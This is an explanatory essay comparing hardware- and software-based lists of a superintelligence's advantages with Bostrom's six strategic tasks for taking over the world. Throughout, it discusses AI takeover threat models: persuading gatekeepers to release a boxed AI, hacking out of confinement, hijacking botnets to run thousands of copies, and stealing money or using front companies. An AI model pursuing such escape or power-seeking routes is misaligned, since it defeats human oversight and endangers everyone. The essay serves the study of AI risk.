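# Substrate-Based and Task-Based Accounts of a Superintelligence's Advantage

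## Two ways of listing a superintelligence's advantages

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind, usually a machine, that far exceeds human beings in nearly every kind of thinking. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) ask whether such a machine could take control of the world if it wanted to. They have tended to answer with one of two kinds of list. One kind covers properties of the digital substrate, meaning the hardware and software on which the machine's mind would run. For example, it could think faster than a brain, remember more, and copy itself. The other kind covers strategic tasks, such as hacking, persuasion or weapons research, where success changes who holds power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the second kind prominent in his book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), though the book also has a long list of the first kind.

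Both lists concern ability, not motive. Bostrom discussed motive in a separate chapter. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of the book, sums up Bostrom's view in two claims: almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and agents with very different final goals would still mostly have reason to preserve themselves and gather resources. Even if both claims are right, a machine might seek control and fail to get it, as most people who wanted to rule the world have.

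In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) used numbered premises to argue that there will be superintelligence. This is the best-known argument for that conclusion, but it does not establish that a superintelligence would be very powerful. That takes a further argument, which usually starts with a list of the machine's advantages.

### The terms

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) distinguished two types of digital mind (a mind that runs on a computer). An upload, also called a whole brain emulation, reproduces a particular person's brain in software closely enough to think much as the person did. Engineers design an artificial general intelligence (AGI) from computer science principles, and it may have little in common with human psychology. Some advantages depend on the type. Anyone with enough hardware could copy either, but an upload may be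 harder to improve, since its makers could reproduce a brain without fully understanding it.

Definitions of superintelligence differ in how far a system must surpass humans. Bostrom defines it as “any intellect that greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans” in virtually all domains, a wording given in the opening post of the online *Superintelligence Reading Group*. Chalmers set a higher threshold, requiring a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He acknowledged that this assumes there is such a thing as intelligence and that it can be compared between systems.

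Chalmers also distinguished speed from intelligence, so a machine that merely runs faster has an advantage but does not count as more intelligent. Bostrom, by contrast, recognized three forms of superintelligence, one of which is a mind that does what a human mind does, only much faster. The other two are a large collective of minds and a mind of higher quality.

Sotala uses "optimization power" to mean an agent's general ability to achieve its goals. It is broader than intelligence because it includes the agent's allies and resources, and its ability to obtain more of them. A mediocre general with an army has more optimization power than a brilliant general in a prison cell. For Sotala, the danger of digital minds is that as a group they might come to have more optimization power than humanity, along with very different goals.

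Bostrom used the same phrase for something narrower, namely the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent. As Brundage explains, Bostrom treated the growth of intelligence as this effort divided by “recalcitrance”, the difficulty of making further improvements:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

That formula is about how fast a system improves. For the question of who ends up in control, Sotala's sense is the relevant one.

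A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let one agent or project take control of the world. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that whether a lead is large enough depends on the agent's situation, since a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. A takeover here means an AI system gaining control of the world against human wishes. A decisive strategic advantage can exist without a takeover. A government might hold one because it owns an obedient machine, or a machine might hold one and never use it.

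### The lists side by side

A moving company can be described by its staff and equipment, such as forty people, twelve trucks and a warehouse, or by what it can get done, such as emptying an office tower over a weekend or relocating a hospital without interrupting care. An auditor can check the first description by counting, and it stays true in a month when no work comes in, but it leaves a competitor guessing who will win the next big contract. The second description is much closer to what the competitor wants to know, though if he doubts it, he will ask about the staff and equipment.

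Bostrom's lists divide in the same way. The left column below is a selection from his substrate inventory, his list of the advantages a mind has because it is digital. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces this list from the book. The right column has all six of his strategic tasks. Their purposes come from Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 8* (2014), a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter.

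| From the substrate inventory (chapter 3) | The strategic tasks (chapter 6) |
|---|---|
| Speed: electronic parts compute and signal faster than neurons | Intelligence amplification: making a system, including oneself, more intelligent |
| Memory: more storage and quicker access to it | Strategizing: achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Copying: exact duplicates, up to the limit of the hardware | Social manipulation: getting support and escaping human control |
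| Editing: changing parts of the mind and testing the result | Hacking: stealing hardware, money and infrastructure |
| Shared memory: copies can load what one of them has learned | Technology research: creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
| | Economic productivity: making money to spend on taking over the world |

The entries in the two columns do not match one to one. Copying could help a machine earn money, search for flaws in other people's software and run more experiments at once, while success at hacking might draw on speed, memory and copying together. No one can work out from the left column alone how much extra speed would make a machine a good strategist, or whether any amount would.

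The left column also mostly compares the machine with a single human brain, while the right column compares it with everyone else. Bostrom calls excelling at one of the six tasks a “superpower”, and according to Grace he meant an ability to count as super only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. A machine could be a thousand times better at hacking than any living hacker and still lack the hacking superpower, if the world's defenders, with their own machines, could together match it.

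The arrival of rivals therefore affects the two lists differently. Suppose ten companies each own an equally capable digital mind. Each mind is still much faster than a brain, and its owner can still copy it, so the left column applies fully to all ten. But none of them has a superpower, because none exceeds the other nine.

A machine need not begin with all six abilities. Bostrom distinguished a system's direct reach, what it can do now, from its indirect reach, what it can come to do by first building the abilities it lacks. Grace's example is an AI that uses its strength in AI research to give itself social skills.

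### How the lists developed

Both ways of thinking are much older than Bostrom's book. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965, sometimes cited as 1966), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, leading to what he called an “intelligence explosion”. That argument rests on a task, essentially the one Bostrom later named intelligence amplification. Good also compared hardware. In quotations from the paper collected on organism.earth, he gives machines the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation and humans the advantage in imagination.

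There is a companion argument that rests on a substrate property instead. Chalmers traces it to an article of 1985 by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and to a short version of 1996 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who went on to write a great deal about the risks of AI. Suppose that computer speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work, and that the researchers are themselves programs running on the latest computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. The total is

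2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

after which, on paper, speed is infinite. Chalmers called this the speed explosion and noted that the laws of physics would stop it well short of infinity. He also pointed out that it is logically independent of Good's explosion: machines could in principle keep getting smarter without getting faster, or faster without getting smarter. Yudkowsky himself later gave up the argument from hardware trends.

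In March 1993 the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He had introduced the word “singularity” for such an event a decade earlier, and Chalmers credits this essay with popularizing it. Vinge's prediction was about when such minds would arrive, not what they could do to people.

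In a 1994 paper, the economist Robin Hanson considered how a single substrate property, copying, would affect the labor market. According to Sotala's account of this paper and another Hanson wrote in 2008, employers would copy whichever mind was willing to work for the lowest wage until there was no more demand for workers of that type. Each copy would be poor, but as a group they would control a great deal of wealth. Sotala added that whether they could do anything with it would depend on how well they could cooperate. Hanson's work is an early example of reasoning from the left column of the table to the right. Bostrom made the simpler point in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that once the first artificial mind exists, another copy costs almost nothing apart from the hardware.

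Yudkowsky added several entries during the 2000s, and Sotala cites three of his works from that decade. In 2001, Yudkowsky wrote about a "hard takeoff", in which an AGI gathers advantages and influence so quickly that it becomes a dominant power before people can react. In 2007, he suggested that designers could give a machine new senses, such as a "codic cortex" that would take in program code as readily as the visual cortex takes in objects. In 2008, he wrote about recursive self-improvement, where each change a mind makes to itself leaves it better able to make the next one.

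By 2012 there was enough of this material for survey articles. Sotala published his in the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness* and sorted the advantages into four groups: hardware, self-improvement, cooperation, and the handicaps of human minds. He defined an advantage as any factor that may lead digital minds to accumulate more optimization power than humans. His headings mostly describe what the minds are like, but he chose what to include by its effect on their power. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, gave a shorter list of the same kind in a review chapter for the collection *Singularity Hypotheses*.

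Bostrom's book followed in 2014. He placed the substrate inventory, with five hardware advantages and five software advantages, at the end of chapter 3 and the six tasks in chapter 6. He used the two framings at different stages of his own argument, so the contrast between them is not a dispute between him and his predecessors. The inventory comes just before his chapter on how quickly an intelligence explosion might go, and Brundage presents the advantages of digital minds as one of Bostrom's grounds for taking a fast or moderate takeoff seriously. The tasks come after the chapter on decisive strategic advantage and directly before a scenario in which an AI takes over the world.

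Bostrom did not keep the two framings entirely separate. The last entry in his inventory is the chance to give a mind specialized machinery for modern kinds of work, and his examples, as AI Impacts reproduces them, are tasks such as engineering, computer programming and business strategy. Conversely, a machine pursuing intelligence amplification would presumably do much of it by editing its own software and adding hardware, which are both in the inventory.

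## The case from hardware and software

Brains have limits that computers do not share. The skull restricts how large a brain can be, neurons signal slowly, and people can pass on what they learn only by teaching it. The substrate-based argument is that once a program can think about as well as a person, ordinary engineering could take it well beyond the human level. Sotala developed this argument in the most detail, beginning with hardware.

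### Hardware

Sotala imagines a computer just large enough to give a digital mind roughly the processing power and memory of a human brain. Anything its owner adds beyond that is a hardware advantage, and there is no comparable way to upgrade a brain.

In the inventory that AI Impacts reproduces, Bostrom puts the peak speed of a biological neuron at about 200 Hz (200 signals a second) and that of a modern microprocessor at about 2 GHz (two billion steps a second), which is ten million times faster. A chain of steps that takes the chip one second would take neurons firing in sequence nearly four months. Bostrom infers that anything a brain does in under a second can involve little more than a hundred sequential steps. The brain compensates by doing an enormous number of things at once.

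The speed of a digital mind would depend on its amount of hardware and the efficiency of its program as well as the speed of its chips, so a machine with chips ten million times faster than neurons would not necessarily think ten million times faster than a person. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) put the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, at 10¹⁴ and suggested counting each signal across a synapse as roughly one arithmetical operation. If every synapse signaled 200 times a second, which real ones do not, the brain would perform 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. A single 2 GHz chip performing one operation per step would need ten million seconds to do the same work. On these assumptions, the chip would take ten million times longer than the brain to reproduce the whole brain's activity, even though it performs a chain of steps ten million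 times faster than neurons. Real computers close this gap by using many processors, each doing several operations per step. Yudkowsky claimed only that simple, routine thinking might run orders of magnitude faster in a machine, and that the machine's full intelligence might too if it had enough hardware or a good enough design.

Even a small difference in speed could matter. A mind that runs 10% faster than another gains more than a month of extra thinking time every year, which Sotala thought would be enough to beat an equally skilled rival with the same resources.

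Signals also travel slowly inside a brain. Axons, the fibers that carry them, conduct at 120 meters per second or less, while light covers 300 million meters in a second. Bostrom turned this into a limit on size. Suppose that any two parts of a mind must be able to exchange a message and a reply within 10 milliseconds. The message then has 5 milliseconds to travel each way, and in a brain it can cover

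120 m/s × 0.005 s = 0.6 m.

Bostrom's limit for the volume of a biological brain is about 0.11 cubic meters, equal to a sphere 0.6 meters across. His limit for an electronic system is 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic meters, about the size of a dwarf planet. That figure fits signals moving at about 70% of the speed of light, roughly their speed in optical fiber. At the full speed of light, the limit would be about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ cubic meters.

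A human brain takes up less than 1.5 liters, far below even the lower limit of 0.11 cubic meters (110 liters). Bostrom says that skull size and energy supply are more obvious constraints on human brains. But the example shows how large a machine could become while its parts still worked together as one mind. That partly answers a reader who commented when Muehlhauser posted *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’* online. The reader accepted that fast signals would allow faster reactions but could not see how else they would help an AI dominate humanity.

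Engineers can also add more processors, and Sotala noted that recent gains in computing power had increasingly come this way. More processors do not necessarily make a faster mind. According to Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, if a fraction *f* of a program's work can be split among *n* processors, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

Suppose a piece of reasoning takes 100 minutes on one processor. Several processors can split 90 minutes of that work, but the other 10 consist of steps that each depend on the one before, so *f* = 0.9. Ten processors finish in 10 + 9 = 19 minutes, which is 5.3 times faster. A thousand finish in 10.09 minutes, which is 9.9 times faster. A million do hardly any better, and no number of processors can make the reasoning more than ten times faster.

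The extra processors are still useful for larger problems. John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that as people add data, the part of the work that processors can share grows, while the serial part stays about the same. In the example, a thousand processors could spend the original 100 minutes on a problem with a thousand times as much shareable work. The writer Gwern illustrated this in the online discussion of Sotala's draft, *Relative advantages of uploads, artificial general intelligences, and other digital minds*. With a kilobyte of data, a thousand processors are no better than two or three, but with a petabyte, adding processors keeps helping for a long time.

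Sotala concluded that additional processors might give a mind something like a larger working memory, letting it follow more trains of thought at once and consider more when making a decision. As evidence that this would make it more intelligent, he cited studies in which brain size correlates with intelligence among rats, among humans and across species. This evidence is indirect, because brains of different sizes may differ in other ways too. Bostrom also expected larger working memories. People can hold only four or five chunks of information in mind at a time, and he thought a machine with more room might immediately grasp relationships that people have to work through step by step. He warned against comparing human working memory directly with a computer's RAM.

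### Self-improvement

A digital mind that can read its own source code may be able to change how it thinks. It could also experiment on copies of itself. Sotala describes a mind that makes thousands or even millions of copies, changes each one slightly, tests them over a long period, and deletes those that don't improve on the original. Like breeding, this can work without a full theory of how the mind functions. However, the tests might end before a harmful change shows its effects.

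Sotala cites a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology as evidence that better software can matter as much as better hardware. Between 1988 and 2003, computers became about 43 million times faster at solving a benchmark problem in production planning. Hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of roughly 43,000. But this was one well-defined mathematical problem. No one can state the problem of general intelligence that precisely, so the report does not show that methods of thinking have similar room for improvement.

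A mind could also give itself new modules, psychologists' term for parts of the mind that each specialize in one kind of information, such as faces or language. Sotala argued that a mind able to design modules for new kinds of work might eventually outperform people in any domain, even on hardware no better than a brain. If it improved the module that designs other modules, the ones it designed afterwards would be better too.

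The last item in this group is motivation. People get bored and tired. Carl Shulman, cited by Sotala, suggested that operators could save a copy of an upload while it was rested and keen, run the upload until it tired, and then start again from the saved copy. An AGI might never need to feel bored. But a mind that can edit its own motives can also damage them. Sotala's example is an upload that is distressed that its friends are dying, gives itself the delusion that they are still alive, and then may not want to undo the change.

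Ten years earlier, Yudkowsky had distinguished weak self-improvement from strong. Human knowledge has grown faster and faster through weak self-improvement, in which each discovery makes others easier but the brains making the discoveries stay about the same. In strong self-improvement, the gains also go into the intelligence that produces them. He also compared the pace of evolution with that of hardware. By the estimate he cites, the prefrontal cortex (the front part of the brain) grew sixfold, relative to the primate norm, over about five million years. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a sixfold increase takes 3.9 years.

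He thought strong self-improvement would be hard to achieve. At first, human programmers would do nearly all the work of improving the system. He described several stages, from a program that can only tidy up code, as compilers already do, to one that makes the same kinds of improvement as its programmers but less well. He thought a system would need considerable intelligence before its improvements could build on each other, so recursive self-improvement would follow from success in AI and could not be a shortcut to it.

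### Cooperation

When Sotala wrote, raising a child to the age of 18 cost parents in the United States between $216,000 and $252,000, and most people need two or three decades before they can do productive work. A copy of a digital mind would be ready to work very quickly and would need only hardware, so the number of digital minds would depend mainly on how much hardware they could get.

To show how large such a population might become, Sotala estimated how many copies of itself a single mind could run on computers it had taken over. He used three figures from the time. The largest botnet (a network of computers that attackers have secretly taken over) in the studies he cites had 350,000 members. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lend their computers to science, had about 290,000 active clients and a total speed of around 10¹⁵ FLOPS, or arithmetical operations per second. He assumed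 that a mind would need 10¹³ FLOPS, that it could take over no more computers than the best attackers of 2012, and that each computer would be a hundred times as powerful as in 2012. The calculation is then

10¹⁵ ÷ 290,000 ≈ 3.45 × 10⁹ FLOPS for a computer of 2012

3.45 × 10⁹ × 100 ≈ 3.45 × 10¹¹ FLOPS for a future one

3.45 × 10¹¹ × 350,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPS in all

1.2 × 10¹⁷ ÷ 10¹³ ≈ 12,000 copies.

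Sotala called this relatively conservative, but it depends on how much computing power a mind needs, and the estimates he lists vary by many orders of magnitude. The lowest figure he gives in FLOPS for an AGI, 10¹¹, would allow 1.2 million copies. An upload would need between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOPS to run in real time, so the whole botnet could not run even one at full speed. He also cites a study that found that botnets rarely have more than a few thousand effective members, and 3,000 computers would support only about a hundred copies. The calculation counts only arithmetic, although the roughly 29 computers running each copy would have to exchange data over the internet.

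In the same passage, Sotala mentions several activities that Bostrom would later list as strategic tasks. A digital mind could buy hardware with money it had earned, if the law let it earn any. A company-owned AGI might build up property for its owner or try to set up a front company. It could also use hacking and malware. Sotala treats these as ways to get more computers to run more copies on, and he counts the computers as the advantage, whereas Bostrom lists hacking and making money in their own right.

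The copies would also have to work together. Large groups of people often fail to achieve what all their members want because each member gains by leaving the effort to others, a problem the economist Mancur Olson analyzed in 1965. Sotala thought engineers might build digital minds with no self-interest, especially if there were many copies and losing one would hardly matter. Such copies would have no reason to shirk and would not need police or contracts to keep one another in line. Bostrom calls such a group a "copy clan".

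Digital minds could also share what they know. In Sotala's most extreme case, a population keeps nearly all its skills in a few modules that everyone uses, so when one mind masters a skill, the others have it too. Bostrom noted that minds can exchange memories directly only if they store them in the same format, and he did not expect the first uploads to be able to exchange memories this way.

Readers of Muehlhauser's draft doubted that copying was as valuable as it looked. One of them imagined that copies doing research together would tend to follow up the same references and repeat one another's work, because they have the same interests. They would also have the same blind spots. A billion Einsteins, for example, might all ignore quantum physics. This is a good objection to copies that stay identical, but it is weaker if someone can edit the copies or train them differently, so the value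 of copying depends partly on how easily minds can be changed.

### Human handicaps

Sotala's fourth group is about people. When a question is hard, people often answer an easier one without noticing. For example, when asked how much a company will grow in five years, they may go by its past growth rate and overlook reasons it could change. People who score higher on tests of general intelligence are less prone to some of these errors, including overconfidence. Sotala took this as a sign that limited computing power causes at least some of the errors, in which case a mind with more computing power might avoid them.

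He also discussed a theory that people evolved to hold beliefs that are socially useful, whether or not they are true. For example, someone who is sure of success attracts allies more easily. If this tendency is strong, a mind without it could be far better at reaching correct conclusions. It might also take advantage of people's biases.

People and digital minds could each have trouble understanding the other. People tend to imagine other minds, including gods and machines, as human, so they would often predict a digital mind's behavior wrongly. An AGI might also start without a good model of people. Sotala expected both sides to learn, but if digital minds could easily modify themselves, they might change too fast for people to keep up. He also supposed that an AGI might never have human biases. That is plausible for a machine built from computer science principles, but one that learned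 from human writing could pick up some of the writers' biases.

### The lists compared

Yudkowsky wrote his paper in 2002, but it was not published until 2007, which is why Sotala dates the idea of a codic cortex to 2007. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky recalled that he was still looking to the human brain for inspiration at the time. The table below shows which advantages are listed separately in his list and in the three later ones.

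| Advantage | Yudkowsky | Sotala | Muehlhauser and Salamon | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster sequential steps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More hardware | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Faster signals within the mind | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Changing one's own design | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New senses or modules | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copying a whole mind | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copies with a common goal | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
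| Sharing memories or skills | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Freedom from human flaws in reasoning or motivation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Copying is the most surprising omission from the earliest list. Yudkowsky thought that people work in groups because a single brain's power has an upper limit. He wrote that six humans have some advantage over one, but one human has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees. A project with a lot of hardware might therefore run one large mind instead of many small ones. Sotala instead divided his botnet's computing power among 12,000 copies. Both assumed that more hardware means more power, but they disagreed about how best to use the hardware.

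Yudkowsky also listed the advantages humans had over the machines of his day. Brains had far more computing power, their hardware supported pattern recognition directly, evolution had refined their design more than any team of programmers could, and their software was proven. He listed the strengths of ordinary computer programs separately, such as not getting bored or distracted, and warned that a real AI might not have them. He wrote that a real AI is no more a computer program than a human is a cell. This is a problem for every list of such advantages, because a mind does not automatically inherit the properties of the chip or code it runs on. For example, a mind could be bad at arithmetic even if its processor makes almost no arithmetical errors.

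Bostrom's inventory covers physical limits more extensively than the others do, and it alone treats reliability and lifespan separately. Brains tire after a few hours and decline after a few decades, while microprocessors do neither. He left out human reasoning errors as a category, so his list keeps more strictly to substrate properties than Sotala's does.

### What the advantages depend on

Sotala thought most of these advantages depended on how quickly hardware improves and how easy minds are to modify, and he did not claim that digital minds would have all of them.

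Hardware matters directly and also because copies need computers to run on. The order in which hardware and software arrive matters too. If the computers are ready long before anyone knows how to write the program, there is a hardware overhang, meaning that the first digital mind has far more computing power available than it needs. Suppose a mind requires 10¹³ FLOPS. If a laboratory writes the program when its largest computer runs at 10¹³ FLOPS, it can run one copy. If it writes the program years later, when it has 10¹⁷ FLOPS, it can run ten thousand copies on the first day.

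Sotala thought that digital minds could be dangerous even if they developed over decades, and that discussions of them might have paid too much attention to takeoffs lasting hours or weeks. Digital minds might remain no more powerful than people for years, until a breakthrough in hardware made them more powerful. He saw no reason to think that the brain is close to the physical limits of computation. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated that a one-kilogram computer made of ordinary matter could in principle perform 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

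Modifiability matters even more widely. Sotala says that overcoming biases, designing modules, cooperating perfectly, communicating better, sharing skills and getting the most out of parallel hardware all depend on it to some degree. Richard Loosemore had argued in 2007 that minds might not be modifiable in this way, because the behavior of a whole mind may have no clear connection to the rules that its parts follow. An engineer who understood every part might then still be unable to predict what a change would do. Sotala replied that this would slow self-improvement without preventing it, because a mind could still try out many designs similar to its own and keep the best. However, trial and error takes more computing power than working out the right change in advance, so a mind that is hard to understand would depend even more on hardware.

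Loosemore (2011) nevertheless called Good's idea of an intelligence explosion "quite plausible" in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*.

A related question is whether general intelligence has a compact theory, like relativity, or is a collection of separate tricks. Sotala expected progress to be slow and difficult if it is a collection of tricks. In 2002, Yudkowsky leaned toward the second view, describing intelligence as a system of many specialized parts that depend on one another. He was still optimistic about redesigning it, because a designer can plan several changes that only work together, whereas evolution can keep a change only if it is immediately useful.

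### Whether one advantage is enough

In a note to chapter 3, Bostrom describes his list as disjunctive, meaning that a single advantage would suffice if it were large enough. If each of his ten advantages had an independent, even chance of being real and large, an argument that required at least one of them would succeed about 999 times in a thousand, compared with about once in a thousand for an argument that required all ten.

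The chances are not independent, though, if Sotala is right about what the advantages depend on. If minds prove hard to modify, several advantages on the list would weaken together. The argument partly survives this, since faster hardware and copying do not require anyone to understand the mind involved. However, speed alone could make a mind superintelligent by Bostrom's definition without being enough to give it control of the world.

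In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a similar claim about winning. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the companion website to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, never sleep, copy themselves and trade experiences. It says that strong superiority on only “one or two dimensions” may be enough for a decisive advantage. As evidence, it notes that groups of people have repeatedly exploited fairly small leads in science, technology and strategic planning. Those leads are closer to Bostrom's tasks than to substrate properties. The history may show that a modest lead in technology can decide a conflict, but it does not show whether fast thinking or easy copying would produce such a lead.

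### The inventory in 2026

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, returned to the digital advantages in a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, a company developing advanced AI. They define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. As a rough standard, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The ASI must reliably outperform them in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because otherwise they could, in theory, match the ASI at anything by first building an ASI of their own.

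This is a much higher standard than beating one person, but unlike Bostrom's test for a superpower, it doesn't account for rivals with their own machines.

The report has a table of six digital advantages:

- faster input and output
- faster internal processing
- larger working memory and more memorization
- the ability to move from one computer to another
- exact copying, including of everything a system has learned
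- sharing experience at high speed

Most of these advantages would have been familiar to readers in 2012, but the report can now point to existing systems that have some of them. Language models can take in several books in seconds, and they have memorized large parts of the internet. The report also explains how copies of a system could share what they learn. When identical copies learn separately, engineers can average the resulting changes and apply the average to every copy. Sharing is limited, though, because an agent may not be able to learn how to make decisions from recordings of another agent's actions alone.

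Genewein and colleagues chose entries for their table that grow with computing power. The table omits self-modification, which has its own group in Sotala's survey. The report presents it later as one of four possible routes from AGI to ASI. The table also omits common goals. The report does describe a possible future society of nearly identical systems that cooperate extremely closely, but it gives equal weight to a market of competing specialists.

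All six advantages grow with computing power, so Sotala's question about hardware matters at least as much here as it did for him. The report estimates that each year computing per dollar rises by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware rises by a factor of 2.5, and algorithms need about a third as much computing for the same result. Together, these multiply "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, by about 11 a year, which the report rounds down to ten. Ten more years at that rate would multiply the total by ten billion. The report stresses that all three figures are uncertain, and it does not claim that abilities would grow in proportion. If each further gain in ability took ten times as much computing as the last, tenfold annual growth would produce only steady progress.

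It also gives disadvantages of being digital. Analog computation, which brains use, could in principle need less energy. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence has argued that humans benefit from communicating slowly. People can convey only a small part of what they know in conversation, so they have to form simplified models of the world and of other people. If he is right, a machine that can exchange huge amounts of data has less need for such models and might never develop them, which could limit its understanding. Training on human writing seems to have given current systems some of these human abstractions, but Genewein and colleagues consider it unclear whether that is enough.

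## The case from strategic tasks

Bostrom (2014) opens chapter 6 of *Superintelligence* by asking whether a digital superintelligence that wanted to take control of the world could do so (p. 91 of the Oxford edition). His case for worrying about superintelligence depends on the answer being yes. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university seminar's reconstruction of that case, takes from chapter 6 the premise that a superintelligence would have the “cognitive and physical means” to bring any resources on Earth, including people, under its control.

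He begins by arguing that people dominate the planet because their brains have slightly more faculties than those of other animals, which lets each generation pass on more of what it knows. Anything far more intelligent than people might therefore become extremely powerful. The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that larger brains bring power so reliably. Even if they do, the comparison doesn't show how a machine would turn its intelligence into control.

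### Why Bostrom lists tasks

On page 93, Bostrom rejects two convenient single-number measures of a machine's ability: IQ and the Elo ratings that rank chess players by their results against one another. He isn't interested in how likely a superintelligence is to win at chess, and IQ scores are informative only because psychologists know what people with a given score tend to achieve. For example, people with an IQ of 130 are more likely than people with an IQ of 90 to excel in school and to do well in demanding jobs. If someone established that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, nobody would know what it could do. It might even have less general intelligence than an ordinary adult, because a bundle of special-purpose programs could solve IQ-test puzzles brilliantly and be useless for almost everything else.

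Most IQ tests set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15. If scores followed a bell curve exactly, the highest scorer among eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195. A score of 6,455 is more than 400 standard deviations above the average, so we can't learn what it means from the career of anyone who has ever lived.

Some researchers have tried to devise measures that suit machines as well as people. In a note on page 277, Bostrom describes a proposal by Shane Legg, which scores a learning agent by its expected success across a huge range of possible environments. Each environment's weight depends on its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that could generate it, so simpler environments count for more. Bostrom thought such measures might help people who build AI. They would not help with his question, because we still wouldn't know what a system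 with a superhuman score could accomplish in the world.

This is an argument against test scores, not against the substrate inventory, which Bostrom uses as a premise earlier on the same page. He says the advantages of digital minds are so large that a superintelligent AI may be smart in the way that an average person is smart compared with a beetle or a worm. He uses the inventory to show that the gap would be wide, and the tasks to describe what such a machine could do. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that he treats intelligence as a single measurable quantity elsewhere in the book (pp. 70 and 76), though he explains in a note (p. 273) that he drew one diagram that way for simplicity.

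The list of tasks also gives reason to doubt the common stereotype of a superintelligent machine as a nerd who is good at calculation and bad with people. Bostrom thought this might be roughly true of a seed AI, his term for an early system that can improve itself, because improving software takes mathematics and programming (p. 92). But such a system could gain social skills by improving itself, so there is no reason to expect the mature machine to be awkward.

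### The six tasks

The table on page 94 lists the skills that each task requires and the uses an AI could make of success.

Bostrom lists AI programming, research on cognitive enhancement, and the development of social epistemology, which deals with how groups come to know things, as the skills for intelligence amplification. Only AI programming is specific to machines, so a drug company or a university could in principle be good at this task too.

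Strategizing covers planning, forecasting, setting priorities, and working out how to maximize the chance of achieving a distant goal. A system that could only strategize would need others to carry out its plans.

Social manipulation requires an understanding of individuals and societies as well as skill at persuasion. It would let an AI recruit human supporters and influence the decisions of states and organizations. If its makers had "boxed" it, or cut it off from the outside world, it could try to talk them into letting it out. Bostrom describes an informal test of this in a note (p. 283). An intelligent person played the AI and had two hours to persuade a gatekeeper, by text alone, to release it. The gatekeeper agreed in three of the five trials. Five informal trials are weak evidence, but they suggest that escaping might not take superhuman skill.

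Readers found it hard to say what superhuman persuasion would look like. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, one reader suggested that the AI could study a person's internet activity and work out what, if anything, it could say to make that person do what it wanted. Some people may refuse whatever anyone says to them.

Hacking means finding and exploiting security flaws in computer systems. By hacking, an AI could take over other people's computers to run on, steal money, or seize control of infrastructure and military robots. A boxed AI might also escape through a flaw in the system that confines it.

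Technology research is the design and modeling of advanced technologies, such as biotechnology and nanotechnology, and of the steps that lead to them. Bostrom writes in a note (p. 277) that a superintelligence would excel at designing and modeling new structures. But thinking faster does not make a cell culture grow faster, and he adds that where modeling cannot replace physical experiments, the superintelligence's advantage may depend on how much laboratory equipment it can use.

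Economic productivity covers the many skills used in paid intellectual work. An AI could use the money it earned to buy influence, services and hardware. A system that did one profitable thing extremely well would not count as economically productive in this sense. Bostrom points out (p. 277) that an AI earning several billion dollars a year would produce about one ten-thousandth as much as the rest of the world economy. It would have to be good at many kinds of work to have a large direct effect on the world's output.

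Several of these uses appear under more than one task. An AI could escape its box by persuasion or hacking, and it could steal money or earn it. An AI that is poor at one task might therefore get much of the same benefit from another, and people trying to stop it would have to guard against both.

### The relative standard

Bostrom says on page 93 that a system has a superpower if it “sufficiently excels” at one of the tasks, but he does not explain whom it must surpass until page 104. There he compares the system's skill at strategizing, social manipulation and hacking with that of other agents, such as strategic rivals, the people it is trying to influence, and computer security experts. He compares the system with the rest of civilization combined only for intelligence amplification, technology research and economic productivity.

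*Superintelligence 8* applies the civilization-wide standard to all six tasks, which makes the hacking superpower harder to get than under Bostrom's wording. Bostrom does not say why he uses different comparisons for different tasks. A plausible reason is that laboratories can combine their discoveries, so it makes sense to compare an AI's research with their total output. Persuasion is different because people who are each easy to persuade do not become harder to persuade when there are more of them.

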